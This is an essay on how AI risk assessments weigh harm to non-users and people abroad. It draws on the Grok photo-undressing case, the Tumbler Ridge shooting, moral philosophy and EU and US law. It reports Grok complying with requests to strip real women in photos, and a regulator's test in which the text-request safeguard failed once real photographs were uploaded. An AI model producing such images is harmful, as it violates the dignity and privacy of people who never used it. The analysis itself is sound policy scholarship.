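# Whose harms count when AI risk assessments cross national borders

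## How a risk assessment counts people

To assess the risk of an AI system, an assessor estimates what harm the system may do and judges whether that harm is acceptable. Companies do this before they release a model, and governments do it when they license an export, investigate a product or choose a weapon. The people the system can hurt may live outside the assessor's country, and many of them have never used it. Whether the system goes ahead can depend on whether the assessor counts their injuries and how much weight the assessor gives them.

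On 30 December 2025, xAI, the American company that makes the chatbot Grok, updated the document that sets its conditions for releasing models. The following night, Julie Yukari, a 31-year-old musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat, on X, the social network that xAI owns and where users have access to Grok. The next day she saw that other users were asking Grok to alter the photo to strip her down to a bikini. She assumed Grok would refuse, but it complied, and nearly naked pictures of her spread across X, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026). When she protested, copycats asked for more explicit ones.

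xAI (2025) covered two main kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control over a model, and set two numerical tests for release. The model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on a benchmark that puts models under pressure to be dishonest. A model could pass both tests and still produce sexual images of real people on request. The document does not mention such images. xAI did train its public models to decline requests that showed clear intent to commit a crime with a risk of severe harm, but it set no test of whether they would decline to make these images.

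### Users and non-users, residents and foreigners

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths is an expected harm of ten deaths. A hazard is an event or activity that could cause harm. Editing strangers' photographs, for example, is a hazard, and the risk depends on how often people do it and how badly it harms the victims.

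A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. xAI (2026) counts Grok among its frontier models in a later version of its framework. A user is someone who gives such a system instructions or takes its answers. A non-user is someone the system affects even though they do not use it. Yukari had an account on X, but she was a non-user of Grok here because other people typed the requests. Brazil's data protection agency, ANPD (2026), concluded that Grok's design also exposed people who do not use X at all.

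Foreign harm is harm to people who live outside the country where the developer or the deciding government is based. The term is relative, so Yukari was a foreigner to xAI but a resident to the Brazilian authorities. It depends on residence, not citizenship, so a Brazilian living in Texas counts as a resident when an American body decides.

A person can be on the wrong side of one division but not the other, though the most exposed people, like Yukari, are on the wrong side of both. A Brazilian who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice is a foreign user, while an American woman whose photo a stranger alters is a resident non-user. In the February 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, people from the same town were on opposite sides of the line between users and non-users. The shooter, who killed eight people, had held an account with ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company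 OpenAI, according to the Associated Press (2026). The victims were non-users, at least as far as the attack was concerned, and both they and the shooter were foreigners to OpenAI.

Users have some influence over a company because they can stop paying, so a company that hurts its users loses business. Non-users lack that influence. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure, because a developer that does not bear the full cost of harm to third parties has less reason to prevent it. Their example is sexual imagery that people make of others without consent. Residents of the country where the decision is made can vote, complain to a regulator and sue close to home, but foreigners mostly cannot do these things there. A foreign user therefore has some commercial influence and little political influence, a resident non-user has the reverse, and a foreign non-user has hardly any of either.

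This also limits what we can conclude from the Grok case. If Grok had refused to undress people in images, it would have protected women in Ohio as well as in Rio. The release conditions left out a kind of harm that falls on non-users everywhere, and there is no sign that anyone at xAI thought Brazilians mattered less. Foreigners often get protection incidentally, because a safeguard that the assessor adopts for residents also works for everyone else. They lose that protection when the harm at home is too small to justify the safeguard and most of the harm falls abroad.

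### Who assesses, and what they decide

Developers make the decisions with the widest reach. They decide whether to train a model, whether to release it, to whom, and with which safeguards. Under its June 2026 framework, xAI estimates the probability and severity of harm in four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company can add other risks, and it releases a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It largely makes that judgement itself, because no established mechanism exists for checking, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk, as Bengio and colleagues found.

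Governments are involved at several points. AI safety or security institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and report their findings, but they generally leave the release decision to the developer. Export licensing offices decide whether chips, models or surveillance tools may leave the country and who may buy them. Armed forces decide whether to adopt a system and then, for each strike, whether to act on its output. Regulators decide whether a product may stay on their market and on what terms.

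A regulator in the victim's country has good reason to count the victim, but it often acts only after the harm has occurred. In Brazil, ANPD, the consumer agency and federal prosecutors told X on 20 January 2026 to prevent the circulation of fake sexual images, nearly three weeks after Yukari's pictures appeared. *Brazil issues recommendation for X to tackle fake sexualized content through Grok* (Barbosa and Romani, 2026) reported that the three bodies reserved the right to take further measures. By then, ANPD noted, Malaysia and Indonesia had restricted access to Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. The European Union's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect only in December 2026, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The body that could have prevented the harm did not have it on its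 list, which left the harm to regulators that could act only once the product was in use.

### A simple counting model

A small model helps to keep apart the ways in which an assessment can go wrong. Divide everyone whom a system may affect into groups, such as resident users or foreign non-users. Then:

assessed value = benefit − Σ (c × q × w × expected harm)

The sum runs over the groups. The scope term c is 1 if the group is in scope and 0 otherwise. The detection term q is the share of the group's expected harm that testing detects. The weight w is how much the assessor counts each unit of that harm, with 1 as full weight. The assessor approves the system if the result is above zero.

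Suppose a system has a benefit of 100, an expected harm of 20 to residents and an expected harm of 120 to foreigners, in illustrative units. In this example, the assessor accounts for the harm to residents perfectly, so only the treatment of foreigners varies.

| Treatment of the foreign harm | Foreign harm entered | Assessed value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope, fully detected, full weight | 120 | −40 | Reject |
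| Out of scope (c = 0) | 0 | +80 | Approve |
| A quarter detected (q = 0.25) | 30 | +50 | Approve |
| Half weight (w = 0.5) | 60 | +20 | Approve |

Each flaw alone turns a rejection into an approval. Benefit minus domestic harm is 80, so the system passes whenever the assessor enters less than 80 of the 120, that is, when c × q × w is below two thirds.

Because the terms are multiplied, flaws that would not change a decision separately can change it together. Suppose testing finds 80% of the foreign harm and the assessor gives it full weight. The entry is 96, the result is −16, and the assessor rightly rejects the system. A weight of 0.8 with perfect testing gives the same result. With both flaws, the entry drops to 76.8, the result is +3.2, and the assessor approves the system. Better testing also does not help a group that is out of scope, because q is multiplied by zero.

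Assessors need to count benefits to foreigners as carefully as harms, because leaving foreigners out of an assessment omits both. Suppose a system brings 10 units of benefit and 20 of harm at home, and 100 of benefit and 30 of harm abroad. The full total is +60, but an assessor who counts only domestic effects gets −10 and rejects the system. Counting foreigners can therefore favor approving a system. It favors caution when the benefits go to the country making the decision and the harms fall abroad, or when the assessor would otherwise count benefits worldwide but harms only at home.

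### Exclusion, non-detection and discounting

The terms c, q and w stand for three different faults, and an outsider has to look for each in a different place.

Exclusion is usually visible in a document's scope clause, which sets out whose harm, or which kinds of harm, the assessor must consider. xAI's framework of December 2025 excludes by kind of harm. Its scope was wider than California's definition of catastrophic risk, but it focused particularly on that definition: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident of certain types. Such a threshold excludes harm that happens to one person at a time. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images that Grok generated at 23,000 or more, a figure extrapolated from a sample, but no number of such images would add up to one qualifying incident. Ignorance is a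 poor explanation for this gap, because Reuters reported that campaigners had warned in August 2025 that xAI's image generator was in essence a tool for undressing people.

Non-detection is harder to see because the paperwork can look complete. In an earlier proceeding on the use of personal data to train Grok, X told ANPD that its safety team rated the general safety risks of Grok's data processing as minimal. The safeguards it described dealt only with text. The agency took the contrast with later events as a sign that X may have underestimated the risk. That suspicion is fair, but X was answering a question about training data, and Grok could do less then.

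The agency's own tests give more detail on how q works. Between 9 and 16 January 2026, its staff tested the free versions of Grok, using pictures of one of their own officials and none of children. They first asked in words for explicit images of a particular person. Grok made the images but blurred them, blocked the download and would not remove the blur. The staff then uploaded real photographs, and Grok changed the person's clothes and placed them in an intimate, sexualised setting. An assessor who had run only the first test could have reported a working safeguard. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that failing to find risks does not show that the risks are low, especially when testers have limited access or resources.

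Discounting is different again, because the assessor has identified the harm but gives it less weight. Sometimes the discount is explicit, as when an analyst assigns a lower monetary value to a death in a poorer country. Some philosophers defend on moral grounds giving less weight to harms to foreigners, but hardly anyone would defend overlooking a harm on principle. Giving a harm zero weight produces the same total as excluding it, but zero weighting leaves an estimate that somebody can dispute, while exclusion leaves none.

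More often, any discount is hidden in a judgement call, where outsiders can struggle to prove it. OpenAI has said that it considered telling the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's activities months before the attack but did not. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports lawsuits alleging that the officials in charge of the company's public relations overrode its safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. If that is true, OpenAI had detected the danger and gave the people at risk too little weight against its own image. But a company that gave the victims full weight and thought an attack very unlikely might have made the same choice. In the model, the first company has a low w and the second has a low estimate of expected harm, and the two look alike from outside. Nothing in the reported claims suggests that the victims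 being Canadian played a part.

Real assessors seldom write down a sum like this one. Developers' frameworks mostly list dangerous capabilities and thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues note that they typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk. Still, xAI allowed in 2025 that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark had revealed. The model is meant to help identify what such a judgement leaves out, not to describe how companies calculate. It also assumes that assessors err only by missing harm, though they can exaggerate it too.

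Some harms perhaps should not be weighed against benefits at all. ANPD asked whether there was any lawful basis for using the images of the women in the pictures in this way, and found none. It did not ask whether Grok's pleasure or usefulness to millions of users outweighed what happened to those women. On that view, a violation of somebody's rights is a reason to stop, whatever the benefit. Scope and detection still matter just as much, because a right protects a foreigner only if the deciding country's rules extend it to foreigners and somebody there notices the breach.

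## Arguments for and against giving foreigners less weight

An assessor who gives foreign harm a weight below 1 makes a moral claim, even if the assessment doesn't state it. Philosophers who defend such claims appeal to partiality, the view that people may, and sometimes must, favor those they have particular ties to over strangers. The opposing view, impartiality, is that equal harms count equally, whoever suffers them. Most of the writing on this question concerns aid, taxes and inequality, and an argument that succeeds there may not justify giving less weight to foreigners' injuries from a chatbot or a weapon.

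### Reasons for favouring residents

The political theorist David Miller argues in *And Who is My Neighbour?* that moral responsibilities mostly grow out of relationships. If a friend's car breaks down on the way to the airport, for example, you owe them a lift that you would not owe a stranger. Miller thinks a nation is also a relationship that creates such responsibilities, even though most of its members never meet, because they share memories and a culture and want to go on living together. In his view, compatriots therefore owe one another more than they owe outsiders, and a government that acts for them may reflect this.

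The argument is weakest where it moves from friends to millions of strangers. People will feel loyal to almost any group. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, cites experiments in which people who were told they belonged to a group that overestimates the number of dots on a screen favoured the other overestimators, even when the grouping was fictitious. Warm feeling between compatriots is thus poor evidence that they owe each other anything, and racists have warm feelings for their own race too. McMahan still believes in special duties to compatriots, but he bases them on fair play and gratitude, because those who benefit from a shared way of life should help maintain it. This seems a better foundation, though it fits residence more closely than citizenship. The political theorist Robert Goodin (1988), in *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*,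 points out that settled foreign workers often contribute more to a society than they take out.

Thomas Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, bases his argument on the power of the state rather than on national feeling. A state forces its members to obey its laws and claims to do so in their name, which makes them partly responsible for those laws. Nagel argues that this is why they can demand that the laws treat them as equals. Because no world state has this relationship with everyone, he concludes that foreigners can claim humanitarian concern from us but not equal treatment.

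In notes from the Pomona College course *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a student and a professor wonder whether Nagel's argument makes the case for equality weaker under a monarch than in a democracy, since a monarch's subjects bear less responsibility for the rules. Nagel's answer is that even rulers whom nobody chose claim to serve their subjects and expect their willing cooperation. It is harder to see what the argument can offer people on whom a foreign government imposes a risk. Because that government neither claims to act for them nor asks for their cooperation, the argument implies that it owes them less than a colonial governor owes the colony. Nagel limits this implication by holding that everyone owes everyone else protection from violence and rescue from immediate danger.

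A simpler argument for officials is that they hold power and money on behalf of the people who elect them and should serve those people, so a ministry that spends residents' money on sparing foreigners gives away money that is not its own. But nobody can authorise an agent to do what they may not do themselves. A lawyer may argue only the client's side in court, for example, but may not destroy the opponent's property. The argument may also be wrong about what voters want. American cost-benefit analysis has traditionally ignored both losses to foreigners and the losses that US residents feel when foreigners suffer, according to the legal scholar David Dana's *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* (2010), although surveys suggest that residents do value foreign lives. A defender could reply that voters who care about foreigners can elect politicians who do, and that officials should not guess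 how generous other people want to be. That is a fair point about the aid budget, but it does not justify a ministry's plan that itself injures people.

Reciprocity is another argument for giving foreigners less weight. If every government looks after its own residents, everyone is counted by some government, and a government that also counted foreigners would put its residents at a disadvantage against countries that did not do the same. This argument works tolerably well when effects stay within one country, but it can fail when they cross borders. Suppose two countries each have a project that would benefit their own residents by 10 and harm the other country's residents by 15. If each government counts only its own residents, both projects go ahead and each country ends up at −5. If both governments count everyone, neither project goes ahead and both countries stay at zero. In this case,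 reciprocity is a reason to count foreigners, as long as the other government does too.

The main weakness of strict reciprocity is that it protects only people whose governments have something to offer or withhold. A country with no frontier AI developers has no dangerous release to hold back, so the few countries that have such developers would owe it nothing. Miller describes a looser practice, in which countries send rescue teams after earthquakes even if they will never need one themselves.

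### Reasons for equal weight

The best-known argument for impartiality is Peter Singer's, from 1972. If you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond, you ought to wade in and save them, even though it will ruin your clothes. Singer concludes that we must prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Distance doesn't make a death any less bad, so if the price of the clothes would save a famine victim abroad, you have just as strong a duty to send the money.

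Miller answers that the duty to rescue the child in the pond falls on you because nobody else is there. A famine victim is one of millions, and you are one of millions of possible donors, so nobody has assigned that rescue to you. This is a good defence of people who receive charity appeals, but a poor one of a developer deciding whether to release a model or a ministry deciding whether to export one. Like the person at the pond, they are often the only ones who can prevent the harm with little sacrifice.

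Goodin accepts that states have special duties to their own citizens but denies that this makes citizens worth more than foreigners. In his analogy, everybody on a crowded beach has a duty to save a drowning swimmer, but they would get in each other's way if they all dived in, so they appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard now has a special duty, which comes entirely from the general duty everybody already had. Goodin thinks national borders work the same way, assigning each person to one government because that is more efficient than having every government look after everyone.

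McMahan objects that this gets special ties wrong, because no parent believes that they are responsible for their child merely for administrative efficiency, or that they could hand the child over if children could be better distributed among parents. The objection is convincing for parents but less so for ministers and regulators, who do hold their responsibilities by appointment. McMahan also agrees that ties between compatriots are weaker than ties within a family.

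Goodin argues that governments may favor their own citizens only if everyone else also has a competent advocate, just as a lawyer may argue one side because the other side has a lawyer too. When a person's protector is unable or unwilling to act, all states share responsibility for that person. A government is a weak advocate if it cannot test a frontier model, or if a foreign developer can safely ignore its complaints. Goodin concludes that in the world as it is, putting compatriots first is often, perhaps usually, wrong.

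### Helping and harming

The arguments for favouring residents all fit best when a state is giving something out, such as money, services or rescue, and less well when it is injuring people. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, who wrote *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), starts from what he takes to be the common view that, when the stakes are equal, duties to help grow weaker from next of kin to unrelated foreigners, but the duty not to harm others unduly ranks highest and covers foreigners as well. On this view, a state may favour its own people when it gives aid, but it does not follow that it may injure outsiders more freely.

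Defenders of partiality mostly agree that it does not extend to harm we do ourselves. Miller rejects Singer's conclusion about famine relief, but holds that we owe it to everyone not to kill, injure or exploit them, or destroy the environment they live on. In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, Miller (2005) requires strict impartiality about harm we do ourselves, and allows extra weight for compatriots in aid and in protection against third parties. McMahan considers parents, who have the strongest claim to be partial. A parent may save their own child rather than two strangers, but may not kill a stranger's child for organs that would save two of their own. Shared nationality is a weaker tie than parenthood, so it can hardly permit more.

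Suppose a government owns a factory on a river that flows into the next country. The factory's waste will kill five people downstream, and a filter costing 10 million euros would save them. If the government had 10 million euros to give away, and could save five lives at a hospital at home or five at a hospital abroad, it could choose the one at home without wronging anybody. The same reasoning doesn't justify skipping the filter to fund the hospital at home, even if the hospital would save six people, because the government would then be saving its patients by letting its factory kill people downstream.

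Goodin found that international law in some ways protected foreigners from harm more strictly than citizens. A state could dam a river within its own territory to the disadvantage of citizens downstream, or let factory fumes damage its citizens' health and property, but it could not do either to foreigners across a border. The United States capped the liability of civilian nuclear operators at $560 million, and Goodin argued that if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had spread pollution to Canada, the cap would not have applied to Canadian victims under international law. He used the law only as a rough guide to settled moral opinion, so these examples undermine the idea that foreigners naturally come second in everything, but they do not prove that the opinion is right.

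Much then depends on what counts as harm. Pogge argues that rich countries harm the poor by upholding the present global economic order, and that poverty abroad therefore falls under the strict duty rather than the weak one. The philosopher Mathias Risse replies that this order does not harm the poor and can plausibly be credited with much of the improvement in human well-being over the past 200 years. They disagree partly about what the poor's situation should be compared with. An AI developer could borrow Risse's reply and say that foreigners are better off with AI than without it. That may well be true of a whole population, but the reply fails for Julie Yukari, who can fairly compare her situation with what it would have been if Grok had refused.

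Uwe Steinhoff (2012), in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, disputes a different step. He argues that even if states harm the poor, it does not follow that their individual citizens do. This objection matters less for AI assessments, because the developer or ministry that approves a system makes the decision itself.

In the counting model, the distinction between helping and harming suggests that foreign benefits may be given a weight below 1, but foreign harms should get a weight of at least 1. Applied mechanically, these weights can hurt the people they are meant to protect. The system in the earlier example brings 10 units of benefit and 20 of harm at home, and 100 of benefit and 30 of harm abroad. With a weight of 0.3 on foreign benefits and full weight on foreign harms, it scores −10, so the assessor rejects it even though it would have left foreigners much better off. Where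 the same foreigners gain and lose, it makes more sense to subtract their harms from their benefits before applying the discount. Their net gain of 70 then counts as 21, and the system passes with a score of +11. Where some foreigners gain and others are injured, the assessor cannot subtract first in this way.

### Risk, misuse and withheld protection

An AI release usually adds a small probability of something terrible rather than making it certain. A ban on exposing foreigners to any risk would be unworkable, since it would ground every aircraft that crosses a border. But the expected harm already reflects the low probability, so an assessor who also gives foreigners less weight because the harm is only a risk counts the same uncertainty twice. If a government accepts a risk to foreigners that it would refuse to impose on its own residents for the same benefit, it is treating foreign lives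 as worth less.

Misuse is harder, because another person's choice comes between the developer and the victim. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital abroad, the criminal is the main wrongdoer, and the developer might say that it merely failed to protect strangers from a third party. Miller lets compatriots count for more in such cases. But the developer built the tool, chose who could have it and decided on the safeguards, whereas someone who merely fails to protect a victim has not usually supplied the weapon. Kitchen knife makers also supply weapons, though, and we do not hold them responsible for every stabbing. I think whether the developer harmed the victims or only failed to protect them depends on how foreseeable the misuse was, how much the tool added to what the attacker could already do, and how burdensome a safeguard would have been. By that standard, the Grok case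 comes close to plain harming, because campaigners had warned about xAI's image generator and Grok itself made the pictures.

When protection is withheld from foreigners, the main issue is who created the danger. Suppose the factory has two outlets and puts a filter only on the one that drains towards its own capital. The factory still produces the poison that reaches foreigners, even if in a sense it has only declined to give them a filter. The same is true of a developer that keeps up its safeguards only for residents. By contrast, a government that offers its own hospitals first use of a tool for finding weaknesses in hospital computers is rationing aid, as long as it did not cause the weaknesses, and is allowed to favour its own hospitals.

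OpenAI's decision not to call the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting falls somewhere between doing harm and failing to prevent it. If ChatGPT did nothing to further the attack, the company was a bystander with unusual knowledge. Even then, Miller follows Cicero in accepting a duty to benefit outsiders when doing so requires virtually no sacrifice, and a phone call takes little effort. But a company that reported every disturbing conversation would send the police to many people who were never going to hurt anyone.

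### Compensation across borders

A state might be allowed to pollute its own citizens' air but not their neighbours'. One explanation Goodin considers is that a nation is a mutual-benefit society. Unlike outsiders, its members share in the proceeds, so they can fairly bear burdens too. He rejects this as an account of who belongs to a nation, since it would exclude severely disabled citizens who will never be net contributors. It is more plausible as an account of when we may impose losses on people, and cost-benefit analysis relies on a similar idea.

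Cost-benefit analysis usually relies on the Kaldor-Hicks test. A project passes if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay them. Economists often defend this by saying that the government can tax the winners and help the losers separately, or that people who lose from one project will gain from another. Both defences assume that winners and losers live under the same government.

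Suppose an AI system produces 100 units of benefit, all at home, and causes 20 units of harm at home and 60 abroad. Its net benefit is 20, so it passes when harm to foreigners gets full weight. Residents gain 80 on net and could compensate the foreigners for their 60. But the two groups share no tax system for doing this, and the foreigners have no particular reason to expect a gain from the home government's next project, so they are left 60 worse off.

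So full weight may not be enough. The assessor could make actual payment a condition of approval, which would leave residents with 20, less the cost of finding the victims and delivering the payments. If that cost exceeds 20, the system should not go ahead. Alternatively, the assessor could give uncompensated foreign harm a weight above 1. At 1.5, the 60 becomes 90 and the total falls to −10. Deaths are harder still to handle because the dead cannot be compensated, so people would have to be paid beforehand for accepting the risk.

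I think cost-benefit analysis should count foreigners' losses, even though foreigners are outside the community's tax system. Some might argue that this is a reason to exclude them, since the analysis measures the welfare of one community. But the test excuses winners from compensating losers only because other arrangements may do so. Where those arrangements are missing, winners no longer have that excuse for leaving the losers uncompensated.

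A better objection is that compensation often fails to reach people at home too, while foreigners do get something back through trade, cheap products and sometimes the courts. The difference is therefore one of degree, though residents who are never compensated can vote against the government that failed to pay them. Converting losses into money causes a separate problem, because poor people can pay less to avoid a harm and so their losses are valued lower. Some analysts correct for this with equity weights.

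### How American policy has valued foreign lives

*Valuing Foreign Lives* (Rowell and Wexler, 2014) examined how American officials trade domestic resources against foreign deaths. The two legal scholars had thought it quite possible that officials had worked out their own principles, but in 2015 Rowell reported finding none and agreed with another scholar's description of the results as a muddle. Most domestic regulation, though not all, valued foreign lives at zero. The practice for foreign combatants wounded in American military operations valued them equally with domestic lives. Disaster aid and damages in injury lawsuits fell in between.

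The two researchers often struggled to establish what the practice was. They saw no sign that officials in one field knew how others valued foreign lives, and some officials seemed not to have thought about the implications of their policies at all. Rowell allows that institutions may have good reasons to use different values, and that disclosing those values can cause diplomatic trouble, but nobody appeared to have chosen either the values or the secrecy for those reasons.

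The pattern also fits badly with the distinction between helping and harming. A state has the most freedom to favour its own people when it is giving help, and its duty to foreigners should be strictest when the harm starts inside its borders. Yet foreign lives had some weight in disaster aid and mostly none in domestic regulation, even though such regulation often deals with harm that starts inside the country.

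Rowell and Wexler suggest a default: officials should allocate domestic resources according to what residents are willing to pay to protect foreign lives. This respects the idea that a government acts for its voters, and it repairs the omission that Dana describes. The default seems reasonable for aid but not for injuries a country causes, because what the country owes the people it harms does not depend on how much its residents care about them. Willingness to pay would also bring two known biases into the assessment of a large AI disaster abroad. Rowell notes that people can value the deaths of many less than the death of one, and that they treat outsiders differently from members of their own group.

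### A say for everyone affected

Even with better weights and compensation, the same people would still make the decision. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea back to Roman law and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion for a democracy, but saw that it might extend to foreigners. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should take part in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly.

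The all-affected principle might lead to giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Who is affected by a decision depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are, so nobody can list the affected people in advance. Angell and Huseby (2020) ask whether the principle should cover people whose interests are actually, probably or only possibly affected. Goodin takes the widest option and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* treats his version as the only coherent one, but objects that it cannot settle where the boundaries of a democracy should lie, which was the principle's original purpose.

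A narrower rule would give the vote only to people bound by the law. It would leave out most victims of cross-border harm, since a Brazilian whose photo someone alters may not be subject to American law. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of this rule and conclude that the all-affected principle must supplement it.

The objection about universal voting is much weaker if influence can mean less than a vote. Fung and Gray mention the right to speak in a council, influence in proportion to each person's stake, and a duty on decision makers to review the effects on the people concerned. Many contributors to their volume would also apply the principle to companies. A developer could meet a modest version of it by assessing harm abroad and letting foreign governments object before a release.

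Some risks cover the whole world, so nobody can avoid them by moving. Fung and Gray take an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions benefit, but others get worse storms and have no democratic means of stopping him, so one country sends soldiers. A frontier model that might escape its developer's control, or help somebody start a pandemic, would impose the same kind of risk, including on people who, unlike its users, have not even agreed to terms of service.

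Requiring everyone's actual consent would give each of eight billion people a veto, so nothing would pass. A veto could also harm people who did not consent to the delay, such as patients who might have been saved by a drug that AI helped to find. The usual alternative is to ask what people could reasonably accept if consulted. The answer will differ from place to place even when the probability of dying is the same, because someone in a country that will benefit little has less reason to accept the risk than a shareholder in the company that imposes it.

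## Whose harm the rules require developers to assess

Developers and officials rarely have to settle these arguments, because legislators have usually decided in the law's scope clause whose harm an assessment must cover. That clause fixes the term c in the counting model. Some clauses depend on where a company sells its system, and others on where the harm happens or how many people it affects, so one law may cover a foreigner whom another excludes.

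### Harm inside the European Union

The European Union's AI Act applies to many companies outside Europe. Under Article 2, a developer in California or Shenzhen must comply if it supplies a system to the Union market, or if somebody uses the system's output in the Union, even if the developer sells nothing there. But the Act mostly protects people inside the Union. It covers "affected persons" only if they are located there, and Article 1 lists protection against "the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union" among its aims.

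Developers of frontier models must also assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level". Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale through the products built on them, and has a significant impact on the Union market. That impact may come from the models' reach, or from negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't specify whose health or safety, but the effects count only if they have a significant impact on the Union market.

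Suppose a model could help criminals shut down hospitals in Nairobi, killing 60 patients. Those deaths alone might have no significant impact on the Union market, so the developer might not have to assess that risk. Usually this would make little difference, because a model that can help criminals attack hospitals in Nairobi can also help them attack hospitals in Munich, which the developer must assess. The limit matters when the danger exists only outside Europe, for example because a model is unusually good at deceiving voters in a Kenyan language, or because the developer turns on a safeguard only for European users.

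Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, also criticise this definition, but they object to the word "market" rather than "Union". They argue that large-scale discrimination can do grave damage without clearly affecting a market. They suspect that the wording comes from the Act's legal basis, a treaty article that lets the Union harmonise rules for its internal market. But they note that the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms, rests on the same article and has no market test, so the legal basis doesn't require one. Removing the test would help Europeans who suffer discrimination, but the duty would still cover only risks at Union level.

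The Digital Services Act also has a geographical limit. Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union, to assess systemic risks "in the Union". These include illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, elections and minors. If the altered pictures of Julie Yukari reached viewers in Europe, X, which is one of these platforms, might have to assess them as illegal content there, but it isn't clear that it would have to assess the harm to her in Rio. Hacker and colleagues explain that a recital in the AI Act extends this limit to AI models built into such platforms. A platform that manages its risks under the Digital Services Act is presumed to have met the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover.

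Foreigners do better under Article 27 of the AI Act, which requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, and the article doesn't restrict those groups to people in Europe. For example, if a member state's consulate in Lagos used AI to screen visa applications, its assessment should cover the Nigerian applicants. Nobody has to do these assessments yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

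The AI Act's definition of a "widespread infringement" covers harm that crosses borders, but only borders between member states. It includes an infringement that harms people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated. A "serious incident" includes the death of one person anywhere, but providers of high-risk systems must report incidents to the authorities of the member state where they occurred, so this rule designates no authority to receive the report if the person dies in Brazil.

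### The export gap

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices, such as social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and treats them badly as a result. The ban covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Under Article 3, placing a system on the market means first making it available on the Union market, and putting it into service means supplying it for first use in the Union. A company in Lyon that builds a social scoring system would therefore break the law by selling it to a French town hall, but not by selling it only to a government outside the Union, provided the company doesn't use the system itself.

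The gap mainly benefits sellers. If the Lyon company kept the system and scored foreigners itself as a paid service, it would be a professional user based in the Union, and the ban could apply to it.

When the Union's institutions reached a provisional deal on the Act, Amnesty International criticised lawmakers for failing to ban exports of technology that would be illegal at home, calling this a "dangerous double standard". A later coalition statement from EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, made the same criticism of exports of banned systems. Amnesty International's *Toxic double standards* supports a call by more than 100 organisations to stop companies from exporting any product banned in the Union. It cites surveillance systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies that were used in China's programmes targeting Uyghurs, and a Dutch company's cameras that police used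 in occupied East Jerusalem.

These examples show that European companies have sold surveillance equipment to police forces that abuse it. They don't show that any company has exported the kind of AI system that Article 5 now bans, since a camera is not a banned system. Separate export rules may require a licence for some surveillance tools. The AI Act's wording clearly leaves a gap, but it is unclear how much trade falls within it.

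Legislators could have closed this gap when they amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but they changed other parts of Articles 2 and 3 and left the market definitions alone. They also added the ban on undressing tools, which covers systems designed to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that foreseeably do so because they lack adequate safeguards. The ban protects people wherever they live, so it covers a woman in Rio if the system is on sale in Europe. But because it uses the same market terms, a European company could still build an undressing app and sell it only in Brazil.

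### Laws that count victims anywhere

California's SB 53 (2025) has a much wider geographical scope. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and summarise their findings when they release a model. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 casualties or more than a billion dollars of damage through one of three kinds of incident: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

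The definition refers only to "people" and doesn't limit where they are. If a model attacked hospitals in Nairobi without human oversight and 60 patients died, they would count the same as 60 patients in Los Angeles. There is little sign that legislators meant to protect Kenyans in particular, and their findings mention benefits for Californians and the California economy.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, but this limit does not apply to the victims.

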